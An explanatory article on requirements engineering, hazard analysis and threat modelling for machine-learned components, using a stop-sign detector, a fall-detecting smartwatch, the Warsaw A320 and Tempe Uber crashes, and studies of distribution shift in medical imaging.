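# Requirements engineering, hazard analysis and threat modelling for systems with machine-learned components

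## The three analyses, and what changes when a component is learned

Engineers carry out three analyses before they build or release a system. In requirements engineering, they establish what must be true in the world when people use the system. In hazard analysis, they look for ways the system could cause harm by accident, and in threat modelling, they look for ways somebody could make it cause harm on purpose. All three were developed for components whose behaviour an engineer had written down, but a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. A typical example is the camera component that detects stop signs for an automated vehicle. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell a stop sign from a red advertisement, or could state that rule in full.

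Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system wants to avoid, such as a collision. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, an automated vehicle that drives past a stop sign into a junction is in a hazardous state. It does no harm if the crossing road is empty, but it could kill a cyclist who is on it. Engineers analyse hazards because the designer has some control over the vehicle but none over the cyclist. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts hazard analysis first in a safety assessment. Engineers identify the hazards, their causes and their possible consequences before judging how likely and how serious each hazard is.

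A threat is a way somebody could deliberately make the system cause a loss, such as by putting stickers on a stop sign so that the detector misses it. The hazard is the same as when low sun blinds the camera, but the risk has to be calculated differently. Kang's lecture slides, *Requirements and Risks II*, give the usual measure of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker picks the unlikely case on purpose, so a pattern of stickers that chance would produce on one sign in a billion appears on every sign the attacker chooses.

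### The world and the machine

Much of this work rests on a distinction that the requirements researcher Michael Jackson drew in *The meaning of requirements* (1997). The machine is the computer and program that developers build, and the environment is the part of the world around it. The two interact only through shared events and states, such as a motor switch turning on or a sensor changing a bit in memory. Customers usually want something beyond these shared events and states. For example, a lift customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the machine has no direct contact with the car's position.

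Facts about the environment close the gap. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after its motor switches off. A machine that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. These two facts connect the machine's rule, which covers only the sensor and the motor, to the customer's wish, which concerns only the car and the floor. If the mechanism wears until the car coasts 10 inches, a machine that follows its rule exactly will stop the car 1.75 inches too high, and passengers will trip on the step.

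Jackson wrote the general relation as "E, S ⊢ R": from the environment's properties and the specification, one can deduce the requirement. A more recent notation splits it into two conditions:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ  and  IMPL ⊨ SPEC

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on its left is true, the statement on its right must also be true. The environment assumptions (ASM) and the specification (SPEC) must together guarantee the system requirement (REQ), and the implementation (IMPL) must meet the specification. REQ and SPEC express wishes, while ASM expresses supposed facts that the machine relies on but cannot bring about. Jackson insists that the deduction require no further knowledge of the environment, so an unwritten fact that everyone relies on counts as a gap.

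The notation comes from *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025). The chapter's example is a smartwatch that uses its motion sensors to detect when an elderly wearer falls and calls for help through the wearer's phone.

| Term | What it may mention | In the smartwatch | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement (REQ) | Only the world | When the wearer has fallen, emergency responders get a call | Responders go to the wearer's home after a fall elsewhere |
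| Environment assumption (ASM) | The world and the inputs and outputs | The motion sensor reflects the watch's movement; GPS gives the place of the fall; responders answer calls | GPS is unreliable inside buildings |
| Specification (SPEC) | Only inputs and outputs | 30 seconds after the input "fall detected", output a call, unless the wearer has pressed "I'm fine" | The text omits the cancel button |
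| Implementation (IMPL) | The running program | Code that follows the specification | The code waits 120 seconds, or an unusually hard fall crashes it |

The assumptions and the specification can each look sound but together fail to guarantee the requirement. If the phone network sometimes drops calls and the specification allows only one call attempt, some wearers who fall will get no help, so the specification needs a retry. The opposite error, which is easier to overlook, occurs when the assumptions contradict the specification. The two can then never both be true, and the entailment holds only because no case could make it fail.

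Testing tools find mistakes in the last row of the table. *Gathering Requirements* calls wrong assumptions a much more pressing problem in discussions of safety and security. In support of this, Kang's *Requirements and Risks* cites a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council, in which bugs in code accounted for only 3 percent of fatal software accidents. That figure predates most learned components.

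Assumptions also differ in what an engineer can do about them. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses about the world, which may not, and from expectations about what people will do. "GPS works indoors" is a hypothesis, which an engineer can test by measurement. "Responders answer calls" is an expectation, and the maker of the watch may need a contract or a training programme to make it true. In van Lamsweerde's example, a car's controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a car parked on a slope could roll away even if every part worked. An engineer who studied only the brakes would miss the cause.

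### Lufthansa flight 2904

The standard teaching case for a false assumption is the Lufthansa accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. An Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

After landing, an aircraft slows down partly by using ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Using either in flight would be extremely dangerous, so the aircraft's control logic blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. The computers could not detect this directly and had to infer it from sensor readings. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions they used. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers of both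 main landing gears were each under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required the load on both gears, regardless of wheel speed.

That day the pilots banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left gear did not register a landing for another nine seconds, during which the aircraft travelled 755 metres. The wheels did not meet the speed condition either, which *Gathering Requirements* attributes to aquaplaning (tyres sliding on a film of water). The crew could not override the lock. When the left shock absorber finally compressed, the spoilers and reversers deployed as designed, with 1,275 metres of runway left, and the aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

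So the implementation met the specification, but the assumption that a landed aircraft always loads both gears or spins up its wheels was false. Retellings tend to simplify the logic. *Gathering Requirements* applies the either-or condition to the thrust reversers, and Kang's slides reduce it to whether the wheels are turning. The difference matters in practice because better wheel-speed sensing could have released the spoilers earlier but would not have affected the reversers.

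The Warsaw case also shows that an incomplete requirement can hide a faulty assumption. *Gathering Requirements* states the requirement as a ban on reverse thrust in the air and calls it a good requirement. The system met that requirement in Warsaw, but it failed to make reverse thrust available once the aircraft was down, which Kang's version also requires by saying "if and only if". An engineer who records only the ban will check whether the sensors could report a landing in mid-air, but will overlook whether they could fail to report a real landing, as they did in Warsaw.

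The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they landed fast and with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have broken off the landing. It listed the aircraft's design among the further influences. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that immediate braking might just have been enough. At the average deceleration it recorded, 2.1 metres per second squared, an aircraft at 170 knots needs about 1,820 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres lay ahead when the right gear touched. However, the seconds that spoilers and reversers take to deploy would have used up most or all of the margin. The commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override, which would make the specification depend less on the assumption.

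### How a learned component is made

The engineers in the Warsaw case could read the rule that failed, but a learned component has no such written rule. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), a study based on interviews with four data scientists, describes the change as a shift from coding to training. Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning in industry, uses examples labelled with the correct answer.

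For the stop-sign detector, developers collect camera images of roads. Annotators label each image by drawing a box around every object and recording what it is. The developers set some of the labelled images aside as a test set and train on the rest. Training starts with a formula that contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A program runs an image through the formula, compares the result with the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the images many times. The resulting set of weights is the model, which turns an image into a list of boxes and names. A reviewer who reads the weights as they would read source code learns very little about what the model will do.

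Finally, the developers test the model by running it on the images they put aside and counting its errors. They keep these images out of training because a model can score well on its training images by fitting their accidental details. Accuracy can be a misleading score when most cases have the same answer. A data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed gave the example of searching for errors in a data set where 10 percent of the entries are wrong. A program that always answers "no error" is 90 percent accurate but useless. Similarly, if 2 road images in 100 contain a stop sign, a detector that never reports one is 98 percent accurate, but its recall, the share of real signs it finds, is zero.

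### What training does to the formula

When a component is learned, SPEC is the first thing that becomes hard to write. An engineer can write that the controller must brake when it receives the input "stop sign ahead", but nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, when the detector should produce that input. The smartwatch example in *Gathering Requirements* has the same problem. The controller gets an exact rule with a 30-second delay, while the model must report a fall when its inputs are "similar to previously provided training data", and the difficulty is in defining "similar". According to the National Academies, the training examples replace the written specification, and such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Whether data can really serve as a specification is disputed. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on a kind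 of smoothness, in which an image between two training images gets an answer between their labels. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

Without a full SPEC, engineers cannot apply the condition IMPL ⊨ SPEC in the usual way. In ordinary software, a mismatch between program and specification is a bug that a programmer can find and remove, but a detector that misses one sign in a hundred may contain no bug. The National Academies give two reasons to expect significant error rates from learned components. Sensing is incomplete, since a lorry can hide a sign and fog can blur it, and the method is statistical, so it tends to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Better training lowers the error rate. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of Kästner's book, advises engineers to treat a model as an unreliable component and design the system around it.

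That advice changes what one can put on the right-hand side of the formula. Suppose the detector misses 1 stop sign in 100 over the whole approach, and the vehicle meets 20 signs a day. It will miss one every five days on average, so the engineers cannot show that "the vehicle stops at every stop sign" if it relies on this detector alone. They can weaken the requirement or strengthen the system. Say they add a digital map that lacks 1 sign in 50. If the map and the detector fail independently, both miss the same sign once in 5,000 signs, or about once in 250 days of driving. But independence is an environment assumption, and a doubtful one. A temporary sign at roadworks is missing from the map because it is new, and the detector may miss it too because it stands at an angle or on a post that the training images never included. The National Academies also suggest letting the vehicle act on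 its uncertainty. If the camera cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle slows down and checks again from closer by. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which the engineers must also check.

ASM grows when a component is learned, because the training data add assumptions to the ordinary ones about sensors and people. The smartwatch's developers may have recorded falls in one network of senior homes, but a wearer who falls on a thick carpet at home produces a different pattern of movement. Such a difference between the training data and the data met in use, called a distribution shift, can make a model perform worse even though the model has not changed. The developers may also assume that the labels are correct. A wearer who is embarrassed by a fall may press "I'm fine", and if the developers later train on that record, the next model's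 training data will include a real fall labelled as a false alarm. The system can also affect which data the developers collect. If people take the watch off for weeding after several false alarms in the garden, the developers get fewer examples from a place where the model already performed poorly.

A model can also get the right answers for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a model scores well on test images from the same collection, because the bears in those images also appear against snow. Testing on images held back from training guards against a model that has fitted its examples too closely, but not against a flaw that the whole collection shares.

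For this reason the National Academies want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification. Two teams are less likely to overlook the same thing. Even so, some assumptions cannot be tested before release. Engineers can measure how well a component recognises unfamiliar objects only by showing it ones they have thought of, and they cannot test whether those resemble the ones it will encounter until it is on the road.

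## Describing how the system and its environment affect each other

Engineers can test an assumption, or design around it, only if somebody has written it down. They begin by drawing a boundary around the system and listing what it senses, what it acts on and whom it affects. Next they write down each assumption about how the system's inputs reflect the world or how its outputs affect it. For each assumption, they record how it could be false, how anyone would notice, and what would happen as a result.

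### The stop-sign detector

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design for an autonomous vehicle. A camera films the road ahead, and software evens out the light, removes noise and resizes each frame. A detector then turns each frame into a list of labelled boxes. An object database combines these results with those from other sensors, tracks each object and estimates its position. The database has limited room, so it merges some objects and discards others. A decision component uses this information to operate the brakes, accelerator and steering.

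Engineers can specify what lies inside the system boundary, but they can only make assumptions about what lies outside it. If they draw the boundary around the detector alone, they have to assume that the camera lens is clean, whereas drawing it around the whole vehicle lets them specify a lens washer. In this example the boundary is the vehicle, which senses the road ahead and acts through its brakes, accelerator and steering. It affects its passengers, a cyclist on the crossing road and the driver behind, who is easy to overlook because the camera faces forwards.

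Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find signs within 80 metres, a distance that rests on assumptions about the vehicle's top speed and its braking on a bad road. If the vehicle starts braking immediately and slows gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres from about 79 km/h. On ice, at 1 metre per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is about 45 km/h.

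The camera also limits how much detail the detector receives. Suppose a sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera spreads a 60-degree view across 1,920 pixels. At 80 metres, the sign is about 16 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the sign is only about 5 pixels wide. Nobody could read a word at that size, so the detector would have to rely on colour and rough shape, which a red advertisement may share.

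### The assumption list

The training data also introduce assumptions. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the vehicle is meant for British roads but the images come from Germany. The developers remove images of German signs that do not apply in Britain. However, most of the remaining signs are on the right-hand side of the road because Germans drive on the right, so a detector trained on them may be worse at finding signs on the left. The images also come from a different camera with the same resolution and similar performance. The developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. To save time, they may start training from the weights of a model made for an autonomous truck.

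Annotators must draw each box around the whole sign, including any part that a branch hides. The developers train the annotators and check a random sample of their boxes. The example describes training on partly hidden vehicles, although the requirement is about signs. This may be an error in the paper, but a real team could easily make the same mistake.

The list below starts with the link from the world to the camera, continues through the vehicle to the brakes and the traffic behind, and ends with the training data.

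| Assumption | How it could be false | How to notice | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign stands wherever the vehicle has to stop | A storm or a vandal knocks it down | Compare detections with a map | The vehicle enters the junction at speed |
| Every sign in view applies to the vehicle | A sign for a motorway exit is visible from the main carriageway | Review all stops on main roads | The vehicle stops in fast traffic |
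| The camera has a clear view from 80 metres | Hedge, parked lorry, bend, low sun, dirty lens | Log the distance at which the detector first finds each sign | The vehicle brakes late or not at all |
| Signs look like those in the training images | Fading, snow, stickers | Test on recent photographs of the route | The detector misses signs |
| Misses in successive frames are unrelated | Glare lasts for the whole approach | Count unbroken runs of missed frames | Later frames do not make up for earlier ones |
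| The database keeps the sign until the vehicle has stopped | A crowded junction fills the database | Replay recordings of crowded junctions | The vehicle drives on after detecting the sign |
| The brakes can stop the vehicle in the distance left | Ice, worn tyres, a heavy load | Compare commanded with measured braking | The vehicle overruns the line |
| Drivers behind can stop too | They follow closely or expect no stop | Record near misses behind the vehicle | Rear-end collision |
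| Annotators boxed every sign, and all of it | They overlook small or half-hidden signs | Have a second person label a random sample | The detector ignores such signs |
| German images can stand in for British roads | Signs stand on the other side of the road | Test on British images | The detector misses signs on the left |
| The training camera resembles the vehicle's | Lens, colours or mounting height differ | Film the same road with both | Tests overstate performance on the road |
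| Synthetic rain resembles real rain | It lacks spray and drops on the lens | Test separately on real rain | Tests overstate performance in rain |
| Weights from a truck suit a car | The truck's camera sits higher | Train a second model without them and compare | More errors on signs seen from a low angle |

No such list is complete, but the third column helps engineers set priorities. If a collision is the only way to discover that an assumption is false, they need either a new measurement or a design that does not depend on the assumption.

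### The operational design domain as a tree

Many of these assumptions hold only in some conditions. The operational design domain states the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather and traffic. Engineers can write it as a tree, in which broad headings split into narrower attributes and each branch ends in a value that somebody can check. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the international standard ISO 34503, divides the domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Part of the tree for the stop-sign vehicle might look like this:

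- Scenery
  - Zone: one British city
  - Drivable area: urban roads with a speed limit of up to 30 mph, left-hand travel
  - Junctions: crossroads and T-junctions, no roundabouts
  - Temporary structures: no roadworks
- Environmental conditions
  - Rainfall: up to 7.6 millimetres an hour
  - Snowfall: none
  - Fog: visibility of at least 200 metres
  - Illumination: daylight, or night with street lighting
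- Dynamic elements
  - Traffic agents: cars, lorries, cyclists, and adults and children on foot, anywhere on the road
  - The vehicle itself: up to 30 mph

"Visibility of at least 200 metres" is better than "light fog" because two people can check it and agree. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO tree into a file that software can check. The software rejects a lane width below 2.7 or above 3.2 metres, for example. The direction of travel has no default value, so an engineer has to choose left or right. For the stop-sign vehicle, that would be a good time to check which side of the road the training images show.

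The tree also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM, offers two modes. Restrictive mode excludes anything the engineers have not listed from the domain, while permissive mode includes it. If nobody thought about horses, a permissive domain commits the maker to handling them. A restrictive domain avoids that accidental commitment, but the system may still encounter a horse on the road.

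For this reason the ISO standard also defines a target operational domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) contrasts this with the design domain, the conditions the vehicle can handle. Engineers can compare the two branch by branch. If the target domain includes snow and the design domain excludes it, somebody must decide who takes the vehicle off the road and how that person or the vehicle will recognise the snow in time.

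There is no general rule for how finely to divide the tree, and the number of images needed grows quickly with detail. Paterson and colleagues vary six features for their detector: rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign at three levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations. Some cannot occur, but 100 images of every combination would come to 172,800 images of stop signs. One more feature with four levels would raise the total to almost 700,000.

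On the other hand, a coarse tree can hide failures. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tested a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller in a driving simulator. Their design assumed that pedestrians are visible. When they varied only the pedestrian's size, the detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its results for adults were more stable. In fog it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late, although the fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. A domain that lists only "pedestrians" would average the results for children and adults together. A sensible rule is to split an attribute if the system performs, or has to behave, differently on the two sides, provided that somebody can tell which side applies.

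Bennaceur and colleagues also separate failures inside the domain from failures outside it. A maker can deal with some failures by redrawing the domain to exclude them. For example, it can reasonably exclude dense fog and keep its vehicles parked in those conditions. But it cannot keep children off a city street, so the system itself has to get better at handling them. After the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 more examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100 percent to zero in normal weather.

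### How the system changes its own environment

An assumption that is true at release can later become false because of the system itself, for example when other drivers respond to what an automated vehicle does. Paterson and colleagues warn that a vehicle that stops for a nonexistent sign may cause a rear-end collision or provoke sudden overtaking. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test vehicle. This does not prove that unusual braking was to blame, since there is no comparison with ordinary cars on the same roads, but it is a good reason to include the driver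 behind in the analysis.

People who supervise a system also change their behaviour in response to it. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are poor at monitoring automation and notice its failures less often when it rarely fails. Improving a detector can therefore make it less safe to assume that somebody is watching. If a detector misses 1 stop sign in 100 and the driver catches nine out of ten misses, the vehicle runs 1 stop sign in 1,000. If an improved detector misses only 1 in 500, but the driver has grown used to it and catches only half the misses, the vehicle still runs 1 in 1,000.

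A feedback loop can also form when a system's outputs become its later training data. *Gathering Requirements* gives the example of an online shop whose recommendations influence what people buy, while the purchases determine the next recommendations. Products that rank highly early on may stay there for that reason alone. A similar loop could affect the stop-sign detector if, to save work, a developer let the current detector label new images and asked people to correct only the boxes it draws. Nobody would look for the signs it missed, so the next detector would be trained to ignore them as background. Having people label a random sample of images from scratch would reveal the problem. In the smartwatch example, where embarrassed wearers deny having fallen, *Gathering Requirements* suggests separating "I did not fall" from "I do not need help right now", so that a wearer can refuse help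 without creating a false label.

False alarms can also lead people to switch a system off. Suppose a stop-sign warning for human drivers catches 95 percent of signs, and its makers adjust it to catch 99 percent but with more false alarms. If a quarter of drivers then turn it off, it catches only about 74 percent of the signs that all the drivers pass. The makers would not see this in a test of the detector, because the warning is always on during the test.

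### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting. The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h), and the nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) away. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's own data:

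| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicts travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions |
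| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicts that she will stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the vehicle's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the vehicle's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the vehicle's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator takes the steering wheel |

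The vehicle hit her at 39 mph. The system had detected her from about 107 metres away, but two features of the software used up most of the time it had to react. Whenever it reclassified an object, it disregarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crossing. It could have predicted such a path from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her. Uber later changed both features. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

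Uber had suppressed the braking deliberately, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

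Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds put the vehicle about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. The software allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, but braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation suggests that the vehicle would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked at once within those limits. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

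A written list of assumptions would have exposed the one that pedestrians cross only at crossings. Uber's operators could have said how it might be false, because they had trained for people crossing elsewhere and told the NTSB that they met them on the road. The fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber might also have questioned the assumption when defining the operational design domain, but its restrictions covered the mapped routes, speed, road type, weather and road surface, not the behaviour of other road users.

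The NTSB also identified an assumption that an attentive operator would see a hazard and take control in time. Uber had evidence against this assumption too, having caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. But about five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle, and its managers rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

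Other failings would not have appeared on a list of assumptions about the world. The loss of an object's earlier positions was a flaw in the software's design. Uber knowingly suppressed the braking and disabled the Volvo system, although a list would have shown that both choices relied on the same operator paying attention. Uber's group also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so even if somebody had written the list, acting on it would have been nobody's main job.

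## Why unrepresentative data undermines each analysis

Developers usually sum up a learned component's performance in one number, such as the share of stop signs that a detector misses. That number depends on the test images as well as on the detector. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of signs by day and 20 percent at night. If 2 percent of the test images show signs at night, its overall error is

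0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%

On a vehicle that meets 30 percent of its signs at night, the same detector has an error of

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%

The general rule follows from counting. Divide N images into conditions that do not overlap, with nᵢ images and mᵢ errors in condition i. The overall error is the total number of errors divided by N:

E = Σ mᵢ / N = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (mᵢ / nᵢ) = Σ pᵢeᵢ

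Here pᵢ is the condition's share of the images and eᵢ is the error within it. A test score therefore holds only for the mix of conditions in the test set. Engineers can calculate the error for any other mix from the error in each condition, but they need enough images of each condition to estimate it. A test set of 1,000 images with 2 percent taken at night has only 20 night images. If the detector misses 4 of them, its true miss rate at night could plausibly be from 6 to 44 percent, which puts the error on the vehicle between about 2.4 and 14 percent. A condition missing from the test set does not affect the score, however often the detector fails in it.

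Developers who judge models by this average can also choose the wrong one. Suppose another detector misses 2 percent of signs by day and 5 percent at night. It misses 2.1 percent of signs in the test set, so they reject it in favour of the one that misses 1.4 percent. On the vehicle, the rejected detector would have missed 2.9 percent of signs, compared with 6.7 percent for the one they chose.

### Where the mismatch comes from

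The National Academies name three causes of distribution shift: gaps in the training data, simulated data that differ from reality, and rare cases that become common. In the formula, a gap raises the error in some condition, simulated data make that error hard to measure, and rare cases becoming common changes each condition's share.

Gaps in training data are difficult to study because rare conditions are often hard in themselves. A detector may do badly in fog because it had few foggy training images, or because fog hides the sign. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using a controlled experiment on FourCastNet, a model that learns to forecast weather from past records. They trained one version on the full records from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed the records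 containing strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 and above, which made up a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same number of records at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested all three on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

The three versions forecast global weather about equally well, so their global scores did not reveal that the one trained without strong storms badly underestimated Category 5 storms. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken. The version trained with random records removed did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

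A gap in the training data can matter less if the model can learn from similar cases elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some intense storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. Strong cyclones outside the tropics did not help, even though their air pressure was just as low, because they work by a different physical mechanism. An engineer who wants to fill a gap in British night images with German ones would likewise need to check whether the German images resemble the missing ones in the ways that affect the model's performance.

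Developers often simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to film, but a simulated condition can look covered when it is not. Suppose a detector misses 3 percent of signs in synthetic rain but 15 percent in real rain, and it rains during a fifth of the driving. The test then understates the overall miss rate by 2.4 percentage points, even though a table of test conditions would show that rain was tested.

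The share of cases in each condition can also change while the model and its error in each condition stay the same. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats many military veterans or people from rural areas. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) offers a way to detect such a change and describes tests in which each of several hospitals in turn served as the new site for a model developed at the others. At four of them, the model did worse than in its internal tests. When the researchers counted only patients who resembled those in the development data, the gap shrank or vanished at three of the four, so much of the apparent decline at those three came from a different mix of patients.

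A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 made dark traffic signals, normally rare, common within hours. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first. That had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the requests piled up. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area. The harm grew faster than the share of dark signals because the cars all drew on the same limited capacity for confirmation. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that they recognised dark signals less accurately than before.

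### Shortcuts and wrong labels

When a model learns a shortcut, such as treating snow as evidence of a bear, its accuracy depends on a condition that nobody listed. The error rate for bears without snow may be very high, but their share of the test images is close to zero.

Hospital data contains many such features. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined four large collections of chest X-rays and warned that models can pick up on breathing tubes, pacemakers and text printed on the image. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model might learn to recognise the drain. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a model to identify which collection an image came from, and it was right about 98 percent of the time, compared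 with 25 percent for guessing. This shows that the images carry a strong signature of their source, but not that a diagnostic model uses it.

More direct evidence comes from pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that ten large models all strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, partly because centres stain tissue differently. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, they systematically confused the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

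Labelling errors also distort the score, because they change which predictions count as mistakes. Many X-ray collections get their labels from software that processes radiologists' written reports, and this software can misinterpret negation. In one case, the software recorded pneumonia when the radiologist had found nothing to suggest it. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two collections, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60 percent of the labels.

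That figure gives six labels equal weight, because the sample had 20 images for each. "No finding" therefore made up a sixth of the sample, although it accounts for 45 percent of the labels in the version of the Boston collection that the study used. The radiologists agreed with most "no finding" labels and with few of the labels for lung cancer. Weighting their answers by how common each label is in that collection raises agreement from 52 to 69 percent for one radiologist and from 59 to 73 percent for the other. They still disagreed with many of the labels, but some of that disagreement reflects how hard the images are to read, since the radiologists also disagreed with each other on a fifth of them.

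### Why held-out images hide the gap

A test set that developers hold back at random from their own collection has the same mix of conditions, shortcuts and kinds of labelling error as the training data. Enlarging it gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs on data like the developers' own, which may differ from how it performs in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that classic machine learning theory assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. A random split ensures that the test data meet this assumption, so the test result doesn't show whether data from the conditions of use would also meet it. *MS-DKC* (2026) lists testing only on such held-back data as a frequent limitation of studies in which models outline organs or tumours in medical images.

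Rafferty and Rajan measured how much such tests can miss. They trained seven neural network designs on each of the four X-ray collections, then tested every model on held-out patients from its own collection and on patients from the other three. The table shows the results for one design, DenseNet161. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, averaged over the six labels. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

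| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert (Stanford) | Tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Tested on ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | Tested on PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

A developer with a single collection would see only the scores in bold. The Boston model scores well on its own collection but close to chance on all the others. The researchers also kept each model's original cut-off for reporting a disease, as a hospital might if it installed the model unchanged. With that cut-off, the models found nearly all the sick patients in most of the new settings but also flagged most of the healthy ones.

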